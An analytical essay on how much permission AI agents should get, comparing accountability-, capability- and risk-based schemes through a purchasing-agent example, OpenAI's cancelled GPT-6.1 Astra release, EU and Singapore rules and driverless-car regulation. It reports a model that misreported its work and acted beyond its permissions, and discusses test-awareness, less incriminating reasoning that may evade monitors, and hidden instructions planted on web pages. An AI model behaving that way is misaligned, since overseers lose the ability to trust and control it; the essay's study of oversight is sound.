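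During research, OpenAI mainly isolates and monitors a model, because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and before allowing it, tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. One test replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, and outside testers examine its most capable models.

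This is a form of graded permission. A model moves up when OpenAI has enough evidence about its behaviour and the safeguards around it, not when it becomes more skilled. Capability mainly determines how much evidence and protection OpenAI needs.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI did not treat competence as enough to justify permission when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing challenging tasks from start to finish without help. If competence were enough, the new model should have had at least as much permission as its predecessor.

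It had become worse in two other respects, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

A licence based on competence would have given this model more freedom. A danger threshold doesn't explain the decision either, since OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical. On Jain's account, the two models differed more in how they tended to behave than in what they could do.

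The faults would matter to a purchasing company even if every order were sensible. At level 4, staff let the agent spend up to £50,000 and learn about its orders from its reports. This arrangement is unsafe if the agent misreports what it did, and the limit is unreliable if the agent exceeds it without asking. At level 2, staff approve each order, so the same faults would do less damage, provided the agent couldn't spend money any other way. The decision therefore doesn't show that such a model deserves no permission at all. OpenAI was choosing whether to give it to a very large number of users, many of whom would not have supervised it closely.

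### Whether staying within bounds is a skill

A supporter of competence licences could reply that GPT-6.1 Astra was less competent than it looked. Staying within one's authority is part of most jobs, and a buyer who overspends without asking is doing the job badly. If developers can test whether an agent stays within its authority, they can make that a condition of the licence.

The reply is partly right, since tests did reveal the problem before the release and can also detect improvement. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own internal use, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

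A purchasing company could run a smaller test of the same kind. Staff could give the agent a £500 limit, ask it for a part that costs £520, and leave a colleague's login where the agent can find it. They could then count how often it asks for approval, uses the login, or splits the order into two payments. If it nearly always asked, the company would have reason to trust it somewhat more than its price comparisons alone could justify.

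But a test of conduct differs from a test of skill. Playing a difficult sonata perfectly once shows that someone can play it, but submitting one honest expense claim doesn't show that she is honest. Skill is what an agent can do at its best, while staying within bounds is something it has to do every time, including when overstepping would help and nobody seems to be watching. A good test of conduct therefore has to tempt the agent without it realising that it is being tested, which is difficult if the agent is good at noticing tests. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses this problem under the name "eval-awareness".

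Testers can also fail to think of the right situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems, but also gave it more chances to do unwanted things. A limited number of staff used it and saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. That is a sensible way to learn, but until staff noticed the failures, the model had more permission than it should have had.

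Even the favourable result for GPT-6 Astra warrants some caution, because the model's written reasoning is also less incriminating than its predecessor's. If the flags were based partly on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags might be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

Tests of conduct are better at showing that an agent shouldn't have more permission than at showing that it should. If a purchasing agent makes one unauthorised payment in 1,000 trials, that is a good reason to keep it at its present level. If it makes none, it could still fail in rare cases or when faced with a temptation that the trials didn't include. OpenAI would like developers to combine such evidence with other evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration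 and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

An agent that never exceeded its authority could still do serious harm if its principal authorised it. With a £50,000 limit, the purchasing agent could pay a fake supplier £40,000 on a dishonest manager's instructions without breaking a rule. This is one reason OpenAI doesn't rely on Astra's good conduct alone. According to 日本時事新聞, the company reserves some of the model's strongest cyber abilities for security specialists it has vetted, so what the model may do depends partly on who is asking.

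## Permission based on risk

Even the capability-based schemes relied on some estimate of harm, since ExxonMobil's reviewers kept a capable system at a lower level when people couldn't undo its mistakes. A risk-based scheme starts with the harm. For the purchasing agent, it extends the earlier rule about checking orders to allow for mistakes that reviewers miss and losses that the company can recover:

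*review an order if error rate × share of errors caught × unrecoverable loss > cost of a review*

Suppose 1% of the agent's orders are wrong, and a review costs £4 of staff time and catches 80% of the wrong ones. The rule then treats two orders very differently:

| | £500 order, nine-tenths recoverable | £50,000 order, nothing recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the order is wrong | £50 | £50,000 |
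| Expected loss without a review | £0.50 | £500 |
| Expected loss that a review prevents | £0.40 | £400 |
| Cost of the review | £4 | £4 |
| What the agent should do | Place the order alone | Ask first |

A review is worth its cost when the company could permanently lose more than £4 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = £500. A limit based on this loss is more precise than a single spending limit for everything. The agent could spend up to £500 without review on custom-printed brochures, which can't be returned, and up to £5,000 on furniture if the seller refunds 90% of the price.

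Under this rule, the company accepts mistakes that it knows will happen. If the agent placed 10,000 of the £500 orders in a year, about 100 would be wrong and the company would lose about £5,000. Reviewing them all would cost £40,000 and save £4,000. A review also wouldn't make the £50,000 order safe, because the expected loss would still be £100 after it. The company might decide that the agent shouldn't handle such orders at all.

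### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

The 80% is an assumption that is hard to check. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything. But when only 1% of orders are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors rejects only eight orders in 1,000, so the rejection rate barely distinguishes a good reviewer from a careless one.

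The company would learn more by planting 50 wrong orders among the real ones and counting how many its staff stop. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The company needs an experiment to measure what share of errors its reviewer catches, because a checklist can only confirm that it has a reviewer.

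Unnecessary reviews also cost more than £4 each if they tire the reviewer. If checking thousands of paper orders lowered her catch rate from 80% to 40%, her review of the £50,000 order would prevent £200 of expected loss instead of £400. This is a reason to let the agent place small orders alone even if staff time were free.

### Judging an act by its worst feature

Another approach ignores likelihood. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of AI agents, score an act on how confidential its data are, how hard it is to reverse and how far its effects could spread. They then take the highest score:

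*risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, spread)*

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to change a price list that all six branches use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change might score 0.1 for confidentiality, 0.2 for irreversibility and 0.9 for spread. Under this rule the risk is 0.9, although the average of 0.4 sounds moderate.

Shi and colleagues divide a trust score by this risk. The agent acts alone if the result is high enough and asks if it is middling, while the system blocks the act if it is low. In one of their cases, the result has to reach 1.2. Trust can't exceed 1, so the formula sets a ceiling on risk of 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83. The price-list change would exceed that ceiling however well the agent had performed.

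That case concerns the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent reportedly got users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen in December 2025. Users had asked it to grab tickets, and it tapped the screen so fast that the apps flagged it as a bot. Shi and colleagues calculate (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) ÷ 0.9 = 0.2, so their system would have blocked it. But the result depends mostly on the 0.2 they assigned to inhumanly fast tapping, which they chose knowing what had happened.

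They argue that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance, because no program can determine, for every possible agent and input, whether the agent will break its permissions. But the company can still estimate the risk by counting how many paper orders go wrong, just as an insurer can price fire insurance without knowing which houses will burn down. The argument is stronger where there are attackers. Someone who hides instructions to the agent on a supplier's web page has picked a case in which he expects it to fail, so the agent's record on pages without hidden instructions is a poor guide.

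The worst-factor rule can also be far too cautious. Shi and colleagues give sending an email the maximum score for irreversibility, so an email asking when a warehouse opens gets the same risk rating as one containing the company's bank details. A company could sensibly use the worst factor to pick out the few acts that always need a person, and use expected loss for everything else.

### Sorting tasks in practice

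Dayos, an automation company whose experience IMDA describes, similarly sorted its IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

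The example also shows how easily people can misjudge reversibility. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, and staff can reset a password again. But if the agent had given the new password to an impostor, staff couldn't have taken back the files he copied before the second reset. Judgments of reversibility have to consider the consequences of an act as well as the act itself.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents standing permission for low-stakes, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get access only when it needed it and only for that task, often after a person had approved. One reason is that outsiders can trick an agent into misusing a valid login. If a purchasing agent always has access to the bank account, they can try this at any time, but they have little opportunity if it has access for only ten minutes to pay a single invoice.

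The system would also automatically cancel an agent's standing permission, and any access it had passed on to other agents, if the agent's reputation dropped suddenly or monitoring software detected suspicious behaviour. A worse reputation is evidence of a higher error rate, which lowers the agent's limit under the review rule. If the purchasing agent's error rate rose from 1% to 10%, its limit for mostly refundable orders would fall from £5,000 to £500. A good record raises an agent's permission because it lowers the estimated likelihood of harm, not because the agent has earned a reward.

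Cancelling permission is no use if already approved acts still go ahead. Shajari gives the example of a trade that a system approves and queues. Before the trade goes through, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. The system therefore has to check each approval again when the trade would take effect, and reject any approval that dates from before the change.

### The European Union's risk classes

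The EU's AI Act makes risk the basis of law. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, an unofficial copy of the text. The European Commission describes four classes:

| Class | Examples | What the Act does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Bans them | February 2025, or December 2026 for "nudification" apps |
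| High | Sorting CVs, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery | Requires risk assessment, logs, human oversight and more | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires disclosure | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Adds no rules | – |

The European Union's duty of human oversight for high-risk systems isn't yet in force, under the dates set by an amending regulation in July 2026. Once it is, it will generally cover a system already on the market only if the system's design changes significantly after the relevant date.

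The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of that duty, requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't require them to approve each act, except when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face. In that case, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

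These classes depend mainly on what a system is for. An agent that rejects job applicants falls into the high-risk class, while one that buys office furniture probably doesn't, whether its spending limit is £500 or £50,000. The Act can therefore require oversight without specifying where a company should set the limit. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting oversight and other requirements to how severe and how uncertain the risks are, which would give companies more guidance within a class.

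### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched its framework, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive guide to using AI agents responsibly. It is guidance for organisations, which assess their own agents, and it covers what an agent can do in more detail than the EU's classes do.

IMDA distinguishes factors that make harm worse from factors that make it more likely. An agent that can change a database could do more damage than one that can only read it, and an agent that plans its own work is more likely to make mistakes than one that follows a fixed procedure. On this view, a company can reduce risk by restricting either an agent's tools or its freedom to decide how to use them.

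The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual acts. It lists payments as irreversible, but suggests that users could require approval only above an amount they choose, so that staff need not approve every small purchase. It also warns that constant approval requests make people careless. If nobody is available to approve an act, IMDA recommends that the system refuse by default. This is sensible for a payment that can wait, but not for an agent that has detected a gas leak and needs to close a valve.

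Under the framework, organisations assess an agent's risks and decide whether to deploy it before they allocate responsibilities, so who is accountable for the agent doesn't determine how much it may do.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that some agents should not be permitted at any level. They rank systems by autonomy, from programs in which a model only produces text, through agents that choose tools and decide when to continue, to agents that write and run new code. They examined 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks increase as people give up more control. For example, mistakes build up over many steps, and acts that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

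Developers can restrict other agents to tools they have chosen, but an agent at the last level writes its own code and might create a way round the restrictions. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify this risk, since an agent under partial human control could provide most of what people want. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

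It isn't clear which agents the argument covers. If a fully autonomous agent is any agent that writes and runs code, the argument covers ordinary programming assistants, including those in sealed test environments where they can't harm anyone. Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that can escape every constraint is clearly dangerous, but few developers would say they were trying to build one.

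Risk doesn't always rise with autonomy. An agent that detects a gas leak is safer if it can close the valve by itself. Even where risk rises, the benefits may rise faster, as Mitchell and colleagues accept for values such as efficiency. The false alarm is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons because a mistake there would be catastrophic and permanent, but that reasoning applies poorly to routine purchases such as printer paper.

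Their argument still supports a narrower ban on permissions that would let an agent remove people's ability to refuse or stop it. Every other safeguard depends on that ability, so an agent that can remove it makes the risk estimates behind all its other permissions unreliable. The company could let the purchasing agent write code to compare prices, but it should never let the agent rewrite the software that enforces its spending limit.

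### People who bear the risk

So far the review rule has included only the company's losses. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels a small supplier's contract. The company spends £200 finding a replacement, while the supplier loses £30,000 of work it can't replace. If 1% of cancellations are wrong, a review saves the company £1.60 on average, which is less than the £4 it costs, so the company lets the agent cancel contracts alone. If the company also counts the supplier's loss, a review saves £241.60 on average and is worth the cost.

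Liability can make the company count that loss, though a firm that can't pay, like Shavell's, would still have little reason to. Even if the company counts everyone's losses, the supplier can still complain that the company takes the benefit while the supplier takes the risk. If a thousand people each save £100 and one person loses £50,000, the total savings are greater than the loss, but that person might fairly ask why she should pay for their convenience.

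Consent would answer her in some cases, such as when a supplier agrees to deal with the agent in return for faster payment. But other people have no such choice. Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent that can read its user's messages and publishes intimate details about the friends who wrote them, even though only the user chose to run it.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because drivers would then need permission from every pedestrian they passed. It is more reasonable to require that people exposed to a risk also benefit from the practice that creates it, or at least be no worse off than under the alternative. Simpson and Müller similarly require weapons that meet their tolerance level to put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would. If the purchasing agent wrongly cancelled fewer contracts than human buyers had, suppliers as a group would have less to complain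 about. If it wrongly cancelled more but saved the company money, suppliers would bear the losses while the company benefited.

### Disasters too rare to count

An estimate of expected loss is also only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose the agent could order the wrong valve for a chemical plant and cause an explosion that cost £100 million. If reviews still caught 80% of errors, a £4 review would be worth its cost unless the chance of that mistake was below one in 20 million. To show that the chance was that low, by the rule of thumb for trials without mistakes, the company would need a record of about 60 million similar orders without an explosion, which it will never have.

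The worst-factor rule does better here, because it requires a person's approval without needing an estimate of the probability. It should apply only when there is a known way for the agent's own mistake to cause the disaster, as there is with the valve. If it applied to every imaginable disaster, the agent would need approval for everything, since even a paper delivery could end in a fatal road accident.

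A company can also calculate the risk correctly and still owe someone an explanation. A supplier who has lost £30,000 may want to know whether hers was among the 1% of cancellations that are wrong, and she can't learn that from the error rate. The European Commission points out that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly.

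### Competence and stakes in medicine

Doctors face a related problem when they decide whether a patient is competent to make a choice. James Drane argued in *The Many Faces of Competency* (1985) for a sliding scale, with a stricter standard of competence for riskier choices. Suppose a man has meningitis, and antibiotics will almost certainly save him. To accept them, he needs little more than an awareness of his situation and a willingness to go along with the treatment. To refuse them, he has to appreciate what refusal would mean and explain it in terms of his own values.

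Buchanan and Brock developed a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They hold that a standard of competence has to balance a patient's wellbeing against his interest in deciding for himself, so the standard should rise with the harm his choice could do him. They accept the odd result that the man may be competent to accept the antibiotics but not to refuse them.

Mark Wicclair objected in *Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk* (1991) that danger alone doesn't make a decision require more ability. Accepting and refusing treatment are answers to the same question, so a patient who understands it well enough to give one answer seems to understand it well enough to give the other. A standard that rises with the stakes also makes it easier for doctors to call a patient incompetent and overrule him when he disagrees with them.

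Wicclair's first point applies to AI agents too. Ordering £50,000 of printer paper takes the same skill as ordering £500 worth, but the company needs stronger evidence that the agent really has that skill, because a higher limit requires a lower error rate.

A standard that rises with the stakes is easier to defend for AI agents than for patients. A patient has a right to make decisions about his own body, and a doctor who wrongly calls him incompetent takes that right away. An AI purchasing agent has no comparable right to spend the company's money, so a company that demands too much evidence loses some convenience but doesn't wrong the agent. The patient also bears most of the risk of his own choice, whereas the agent's mistakes harm other people.

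Even the odd result that accepting and refusing can require different permissions makes sense for an agent. The company might let it refuse a £50,000 offer without approval but not accept one, because staff can usually reopen negotiations the next day, while a signed contract binds the company. If the offer expired at midnight and the factory would stop without the parts, refusing would need approval too.

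## The three schemes applied to the same cases

Governments already grade permissions for one kind of autonomous machine, the driverless car. A driverless car can kill people, but no court can jail it or make it retake a driving test. So regulators have had to decide what these cars may do, and who is responsible for them, without relying on the penalties that apply to human drivers.

### California's permits

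California's Department of Motor Vehicles grants permission for self-driving cars in three stages. A company first tests its cars with a person at the wheel who can take over. A driverless-testing permit then lets it test them with nobody at the wheel, and a deployment permit lets it offer them to the public. At every stage, the company has to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Because the amount stays the same, a company must be able to pay it to enter the system, but this ability doesn't determine how far the company advances.

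In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo car for an illegal U-turn. They let it go because there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The law set no fine for the violation. The notices are useful mainly as evidence, because a large number of them would give the DMV a reason to restrict the company's permit.

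### Britain's named entity

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes into more detail about who is responsible for an automated car. Much of the scheme still depends on further regulations, and the government is aiming for 2027, according to Carrilho on the website Net Zero Compare.

Before a minister can authorise a car, it has to pass a "self-driving test" by being able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The minister judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for city streets in snow. The safety standard must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

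Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", named in a public register. This entity is responsible for making sure the car keeps passing the test, and it should be competent and have a good reputation and sound finances. For journeys with nobody in charge, ministers can also require a licensed operator, whose job is to detect and respond to problems on the way.

The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", isn't guilty of an offence because of how the car drives itself, such as running a red light. If she takes over after the car has put itself on course for a collision, she is guilty only if her own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver. She still counts as the driver for other purposes, so police could charge her with being drunk or having no licence. She loses her immunity if the car has signalled her to take control and the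 time allowed has run out.

This largely avoids the moral crumple zone that Elish described, because the person in the seat doesn't take the blame for driving she didn't control. The handover is the weak point, so the Act requires that she get enough time to prepare and that the car cope safely if she doesn't respond.

Victims can still be compensated when the user is immune. The law firm CMS explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that insurers will meet civil claims. If someone has breached a requirement of the scheme, the minister can also order the responsible company to make amends, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

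The minister can restrict, suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic offence by the car, and can suspend it temporarily on suspicion of one. This seems reasonable even though authorisation requires only an acceptably low *risk* of offending, because one offence can be the first sign of a fault shared by every car of that type, and the minister doesn't have to act on it.

### The freeway ban and the safety record

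On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Other Waymo cars had entered work zones before, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban covers Waymo's driverless-testing and deployment permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other American cities, but its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

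In the same month, Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The ban can be justified even if the 82% figure is accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles, 20 of them on freeways, while Waymo's cars had 180, 40 of them on freeways. The cars would have had 82% fewer injury crashes overall but twice as many on freeways, so a good average doesn't show how safe the cars are on one kind of road. The analysis also ended four months before the cars drove into the closure, and a count of injuries leaves out near misses. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the incidents behind the ban.

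The DMV's freeway ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, because passengers now travel with human drivers instead. A narrower order, covering only freeways with roadworks, would avoid that harm, but the cars would have to identify roadworks reliably, which they had failed to do. The ban is easiest to defend as a short measure while Waymo fixes a known fault that endangers construction crews.

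The two decisions and the safety figure draw on different grounds for permission:

| | Accountability | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British authorisation | The car needs a named entity with sound finances | The car has to pass the self-driving test | The permission covers only places and circumstances where it is safe enough |
| California's freeway ban | No change, since Waymo answered for the cars before and after | The cars had mishandled roadworks and a police traffic break | The main ground, an "imminent hazard" |
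| Waymo's 82% figure | No bearing | Evidence that the cars drive well on average | Evidence that they injure fewer people on average |

Accountability made the freeway ban on Waymo's cars easy to enforce, but it was not the basis for deciding whether they belonged there. The DMV only had to send one order to Waymo. To take the same number of human drivers off the freeways, it would have had to deal with each of them separately.

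### Four versions of the purchasing agent

Waymo is skilled, rich and easy to find, so its case can't show what should happen when an agent has only some of these advantages. Four versions of the purchasing agent separate them:

- **The orphaned agent** reorders printer paper for up to £40 at a time from a shop that accepts returns, and it hardly ever makes a mistake. The manager who looked after it has left, and nobody has replaced her.
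- **The insured agent** gets one order in five wrong. Its insurance pays everybody's losses in full, and a named manager explains each mistake.
- **The valve agent** has an excellent record, and its manager reads its logs and can stop it. But it also buys safety valves for a chemical plant, and the wrong valve could cause an explosion that would cost far more than the company and its insurer could pay.
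- **The articulate agent** makes the same mistakes as a rival agent, equally often and at the same cost. When staff rerun past decisions, though, the results support its explanations in 48 of 50 cases, compared with 20 of 50 for the rival.

| Agent | Accountability-based | Capability-based | Risk-based | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphaned | Staff approve every order | Orders alone | Orders alone | Orders alone, for a limited time |
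| Insured | Orders alone, up to the insured sum | Only suggests orders | Staff review nearly every order | Staff review nearly every order |
| Valve | Orders alone, unless someone must be able to repay the loss | Orders alone | A person approves each valve | A person approves each valve, with a second check |
| Articulate | More freedom than its rival | Same as its rival | Same as its rival | The same spending limit, but more kinds of decision |

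#### The orphaned agent

An accountability-based scheme is too strict here. If one order in 1,000 is wrong and the company can recover most of the £40, a £4 review would prevent less than a penny of expected loss. Nobody outside the company is at risk, so no victim needs an explanation. For much the same reason, List exempted robot floor cleaners from his rule.

Yet the company is permitting all future orders, and its evidence that they are harmless will become outdated. If the vendor changes the model, the agent might start ordering paper every hour, and nobody would be reading the logs. The company can guard against this without immediately finding a new manager. If the bank limits the agent to £200 a month, and the permission expires after three months unless someone takes over, the company can't lose more than £600. A missing manager would matter much more if each order could be for £50,000.

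#### The insured agent

An accountability-based scheme is too generous to an agent with full insurance, because insurance moves a loss to somebody else without preventing it. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders a year and makes 200 mistakes that waste £250 each, for an expected loss of £50,000. Reviewing every order at £4 each would cost £4,000 and, if the reviewers caught 80% of the mistakes, prevent £40,000 of that loss.

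But like Shavell's firm, the company has no reason to pay for reviews if they don't lower its premium. A risk-based scheme that counts the insurer's losses as well as the company's requires a review of any order that could lose more than £4 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = £25.

A capability-based scheme also restricts this agent, for the simpler reason that it performs badly. The two schemes differ only over trivial orders. An agent that buys the wrong £3 pens one time in five is a nuisance, but checking its orders would cost more than tolerating the mistakes.

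#### The valve agent

A skilled agent with a conscientious manager could still cause an explosion at a chemical plant. A capability-based scheme provides no reason to stop it from ordering the valve on its own, and neither does an accountability-based scheme that requires only someone who can explain the decision.

A stricter accountability-based scheme would also require that somebody could pay for the harm. That gives the right verdict, but to apply it the company has to estimate the possible loss and compare it with its assets, which means measuring risk after all. Oddly, if a company a hundred times richer bought the plant, the scheme would allow the same agent to order the same valve alone, though the people working there would be no safer.

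A risk-based scheme works best here because it bases permissions on the risk of an explosion. But a person's approval isn't enough if she misses one mistake in five. The company should add a check that doesn't depend on her, such as an ordering system that rejects any valve with the wrong pressure rating.

#### The articulate agent

Good explanations usually help staff prevent the next mistake, so the two agents wouldn't stay equally risky for long. To keep their risks equal, suppose the company will replace both next week, before anyone can learn from the explanations. The articulate agent then has no claim to a higher limit for buying paper, because raising its limit would increase the expected loss by as much as raising its rival's.

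Suppose the job is to choose between bids, and the company has promised every losing bidder the true reason. The articulate agent can nearly always give that reason, but its rival often can't, so a member of staff has to make those decisions or at least work out the real reason before anyone writes to the bidder. This requirement doesn't depend on harm, since a bidder who gets a false reason may lose no money. The articulate agent should therefore be allowed to make a kind of decision that its rival should not, even though both have the same spending limit.

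### A rule that combines the three

These verdicts suggest giving each consideration a different job:

1. **Answerability is a condition of entry.** Before an agent acts alone, someone must be able to notice its mistakes, stop it, explain why it had permission and pay for the harm it does.
2. **Capability is an upper limit.** The agent gets no task that it hasn't shown it can do, and that includes staying within its instructions.
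3. **Risk sets the level in between.** For each task the agent can do, its freedom depends on the likelihood, size and reversibility of the harm.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a manager who meets the first condition, and staff have tested the agent on stationery, furniture and machine parts but not on contracts. It may not sign contracts, even safe ones. Under the earlier review calculation, it may spend £500 on non-returnable brochures and £5,000 on mostly refundable furniture without asking. It must always ask before buying safety valves. If its manager leaves, it loses nearly all of these permissions until somebody replaces her.

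The rule handles the insured agent and the valve agent correctly as it stands, but the other two cases require changes to the entry condition. If the condition applied to every act, it would needlessly stop the orphaned agent from buying paper, so it should apply only where an agent could seriously harm others or where somebody is owed an account. The case of the articulate agent shows that an account sometimes has to include the agent's own reasons. For buying paper, the company needs a manager who can explain the limit, but for rejecting bids it also needs to know the true reason each bid lost.

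Britain's scheme for cars has roughly this structure, with a named entity, a self-driving test and a list of approved places. It differs in that the self-driving test already includes a judgement about acceptable risk. A draft law from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy offers a different model for clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which the office posted in November 2026 and calls "not set in stone".

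The draft sorts systems by what they do before a clinician decides. If a system only makes suggestions, a clinician must decide. If a suggestion is wrong and nothing on the screen could reasonably have revealed the error, a court would presume that she met the standard of care. If a system acts before anyone reviews its decision, whoever controls it could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider would, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of the controllers. Such systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

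Under Utah's draft, the more a system does alone, the more its controllers have to answer for, but this added responsibility doesn't earn the system its freedom. The draft also stops a hospital from avoiding this responsibility through token reviews. Checking a sample of outputs wouldn't count as meaningful review, and neither would approval by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. The purchasing company would need a similar definition, or it could claim that staff reviewed every order when they had only clicked "approve".

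The combined rule still has two weaknesses. Its upper limit rises with an agent's skill, even though more skilled agents also need stronger safeguards. The company would also apply all three tests to itself. That is tolerable when it risks only its own money, but an outsider like the DMV needs the power to overrule it when other people bear the risk, as construction crews did on Route 101.

### Whether answerability does any grading

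A supporter of accountability-based schemes could object that this rule drops the idea that better answerability should earn more freedom. Accepting responsibility becomes an entry requirement, and once the manager has met it, only skill and risk affect the agent's limit.

She has a good reply, which is that answering well makes the harm smaller. Most of the cost of a fault comes from its being repeated until somebody finds and fixes it. If the company decides how much it is willing to lose to a single fault, it can work out a limit for each order:

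*largest order = acceptable loss ÷ (faulty orders a day × days until the fault is fixed × share of the money lost for good)*

Suppose the company would accept a loss of £6,000, and a fault would affect five orders a day. The limit then depends heavily on how well the people behind the agent do their job:

| What happens after the fault begins | Days until fixed | Share lost for good | Largest order |
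|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the logs until the end of the month | 20 | All | £60 |
| The manager notices in a day, but the agent's explanation is false and staff need three more days to find the cause | 4 | All | £300 |
| She notices in a day, and a true explanation lets staff fix it at once | 1 | All | £1,200 |
| She also phones suppliers and recovers half the money | 1 | Half | £2,400 |

The limit at the top of this scale is forty times the limit at the bottom. In every row, the agent has the same skill and makes the same number of mistakes each day. The rows differ in how quickly people detect a fault, how truthfully the agent explains it and how much they can repair. These considerations matter more for driverless cars, since three cars drove into a closure on the same day and a fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet. The ban came six days after that incident. Britain's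 licensed operators, whose duty is to detect problems during a journey, would directly affect how much harm a fault could do.

The reply doesn't help in the valve case. If one wrong order destroys the plant, it doesn't matter whether the manager would have found the fault in one day or twenty, and she can't repair the harm by explaining it. Answerability can raise an agent's limit only where harm builds up gradually or where somebody can undo it.

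### A ground or only a means

Even where the reply works, it may not give the supporter what she wants. Something is a *ground* for permission if it helps to justify the permission by itself, and only a *means* if it helps by producing something else that justifies it. Good brakes, for example, are a means, because they justify a higher speed only by shortening the stopping distance.

One way to tell them apart is to remove the answerability but keep its effect. If the company buys software that finds wrong orders within a day and cancels them, recovering half the money, the formula still gives a limit of £2,400, even if nobody can explain any of the mistakes. If instead the manager gives full and honest explanations, but faults still last 20 days because the vendor is slow to fix them, the limit falls back to £60. So for the *amount* an agent may spend, answerability looks like a means.

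The supporter might object that such software always depends on answerable people, who have to decide what counts as a wrong order and notice when the software itself fails. She may well be right, and then answerability would be a means the company can't do without. But the company still shouldn't give answerability extra credit. If the manager's daily checks have already raised the limit from £60 to £1,200 by shortening the time until a fault is fixed, a further increase for "good accountability" would count the same benefit twice. A trust score that adds points separately for explanations and for low risk could make this mistake.

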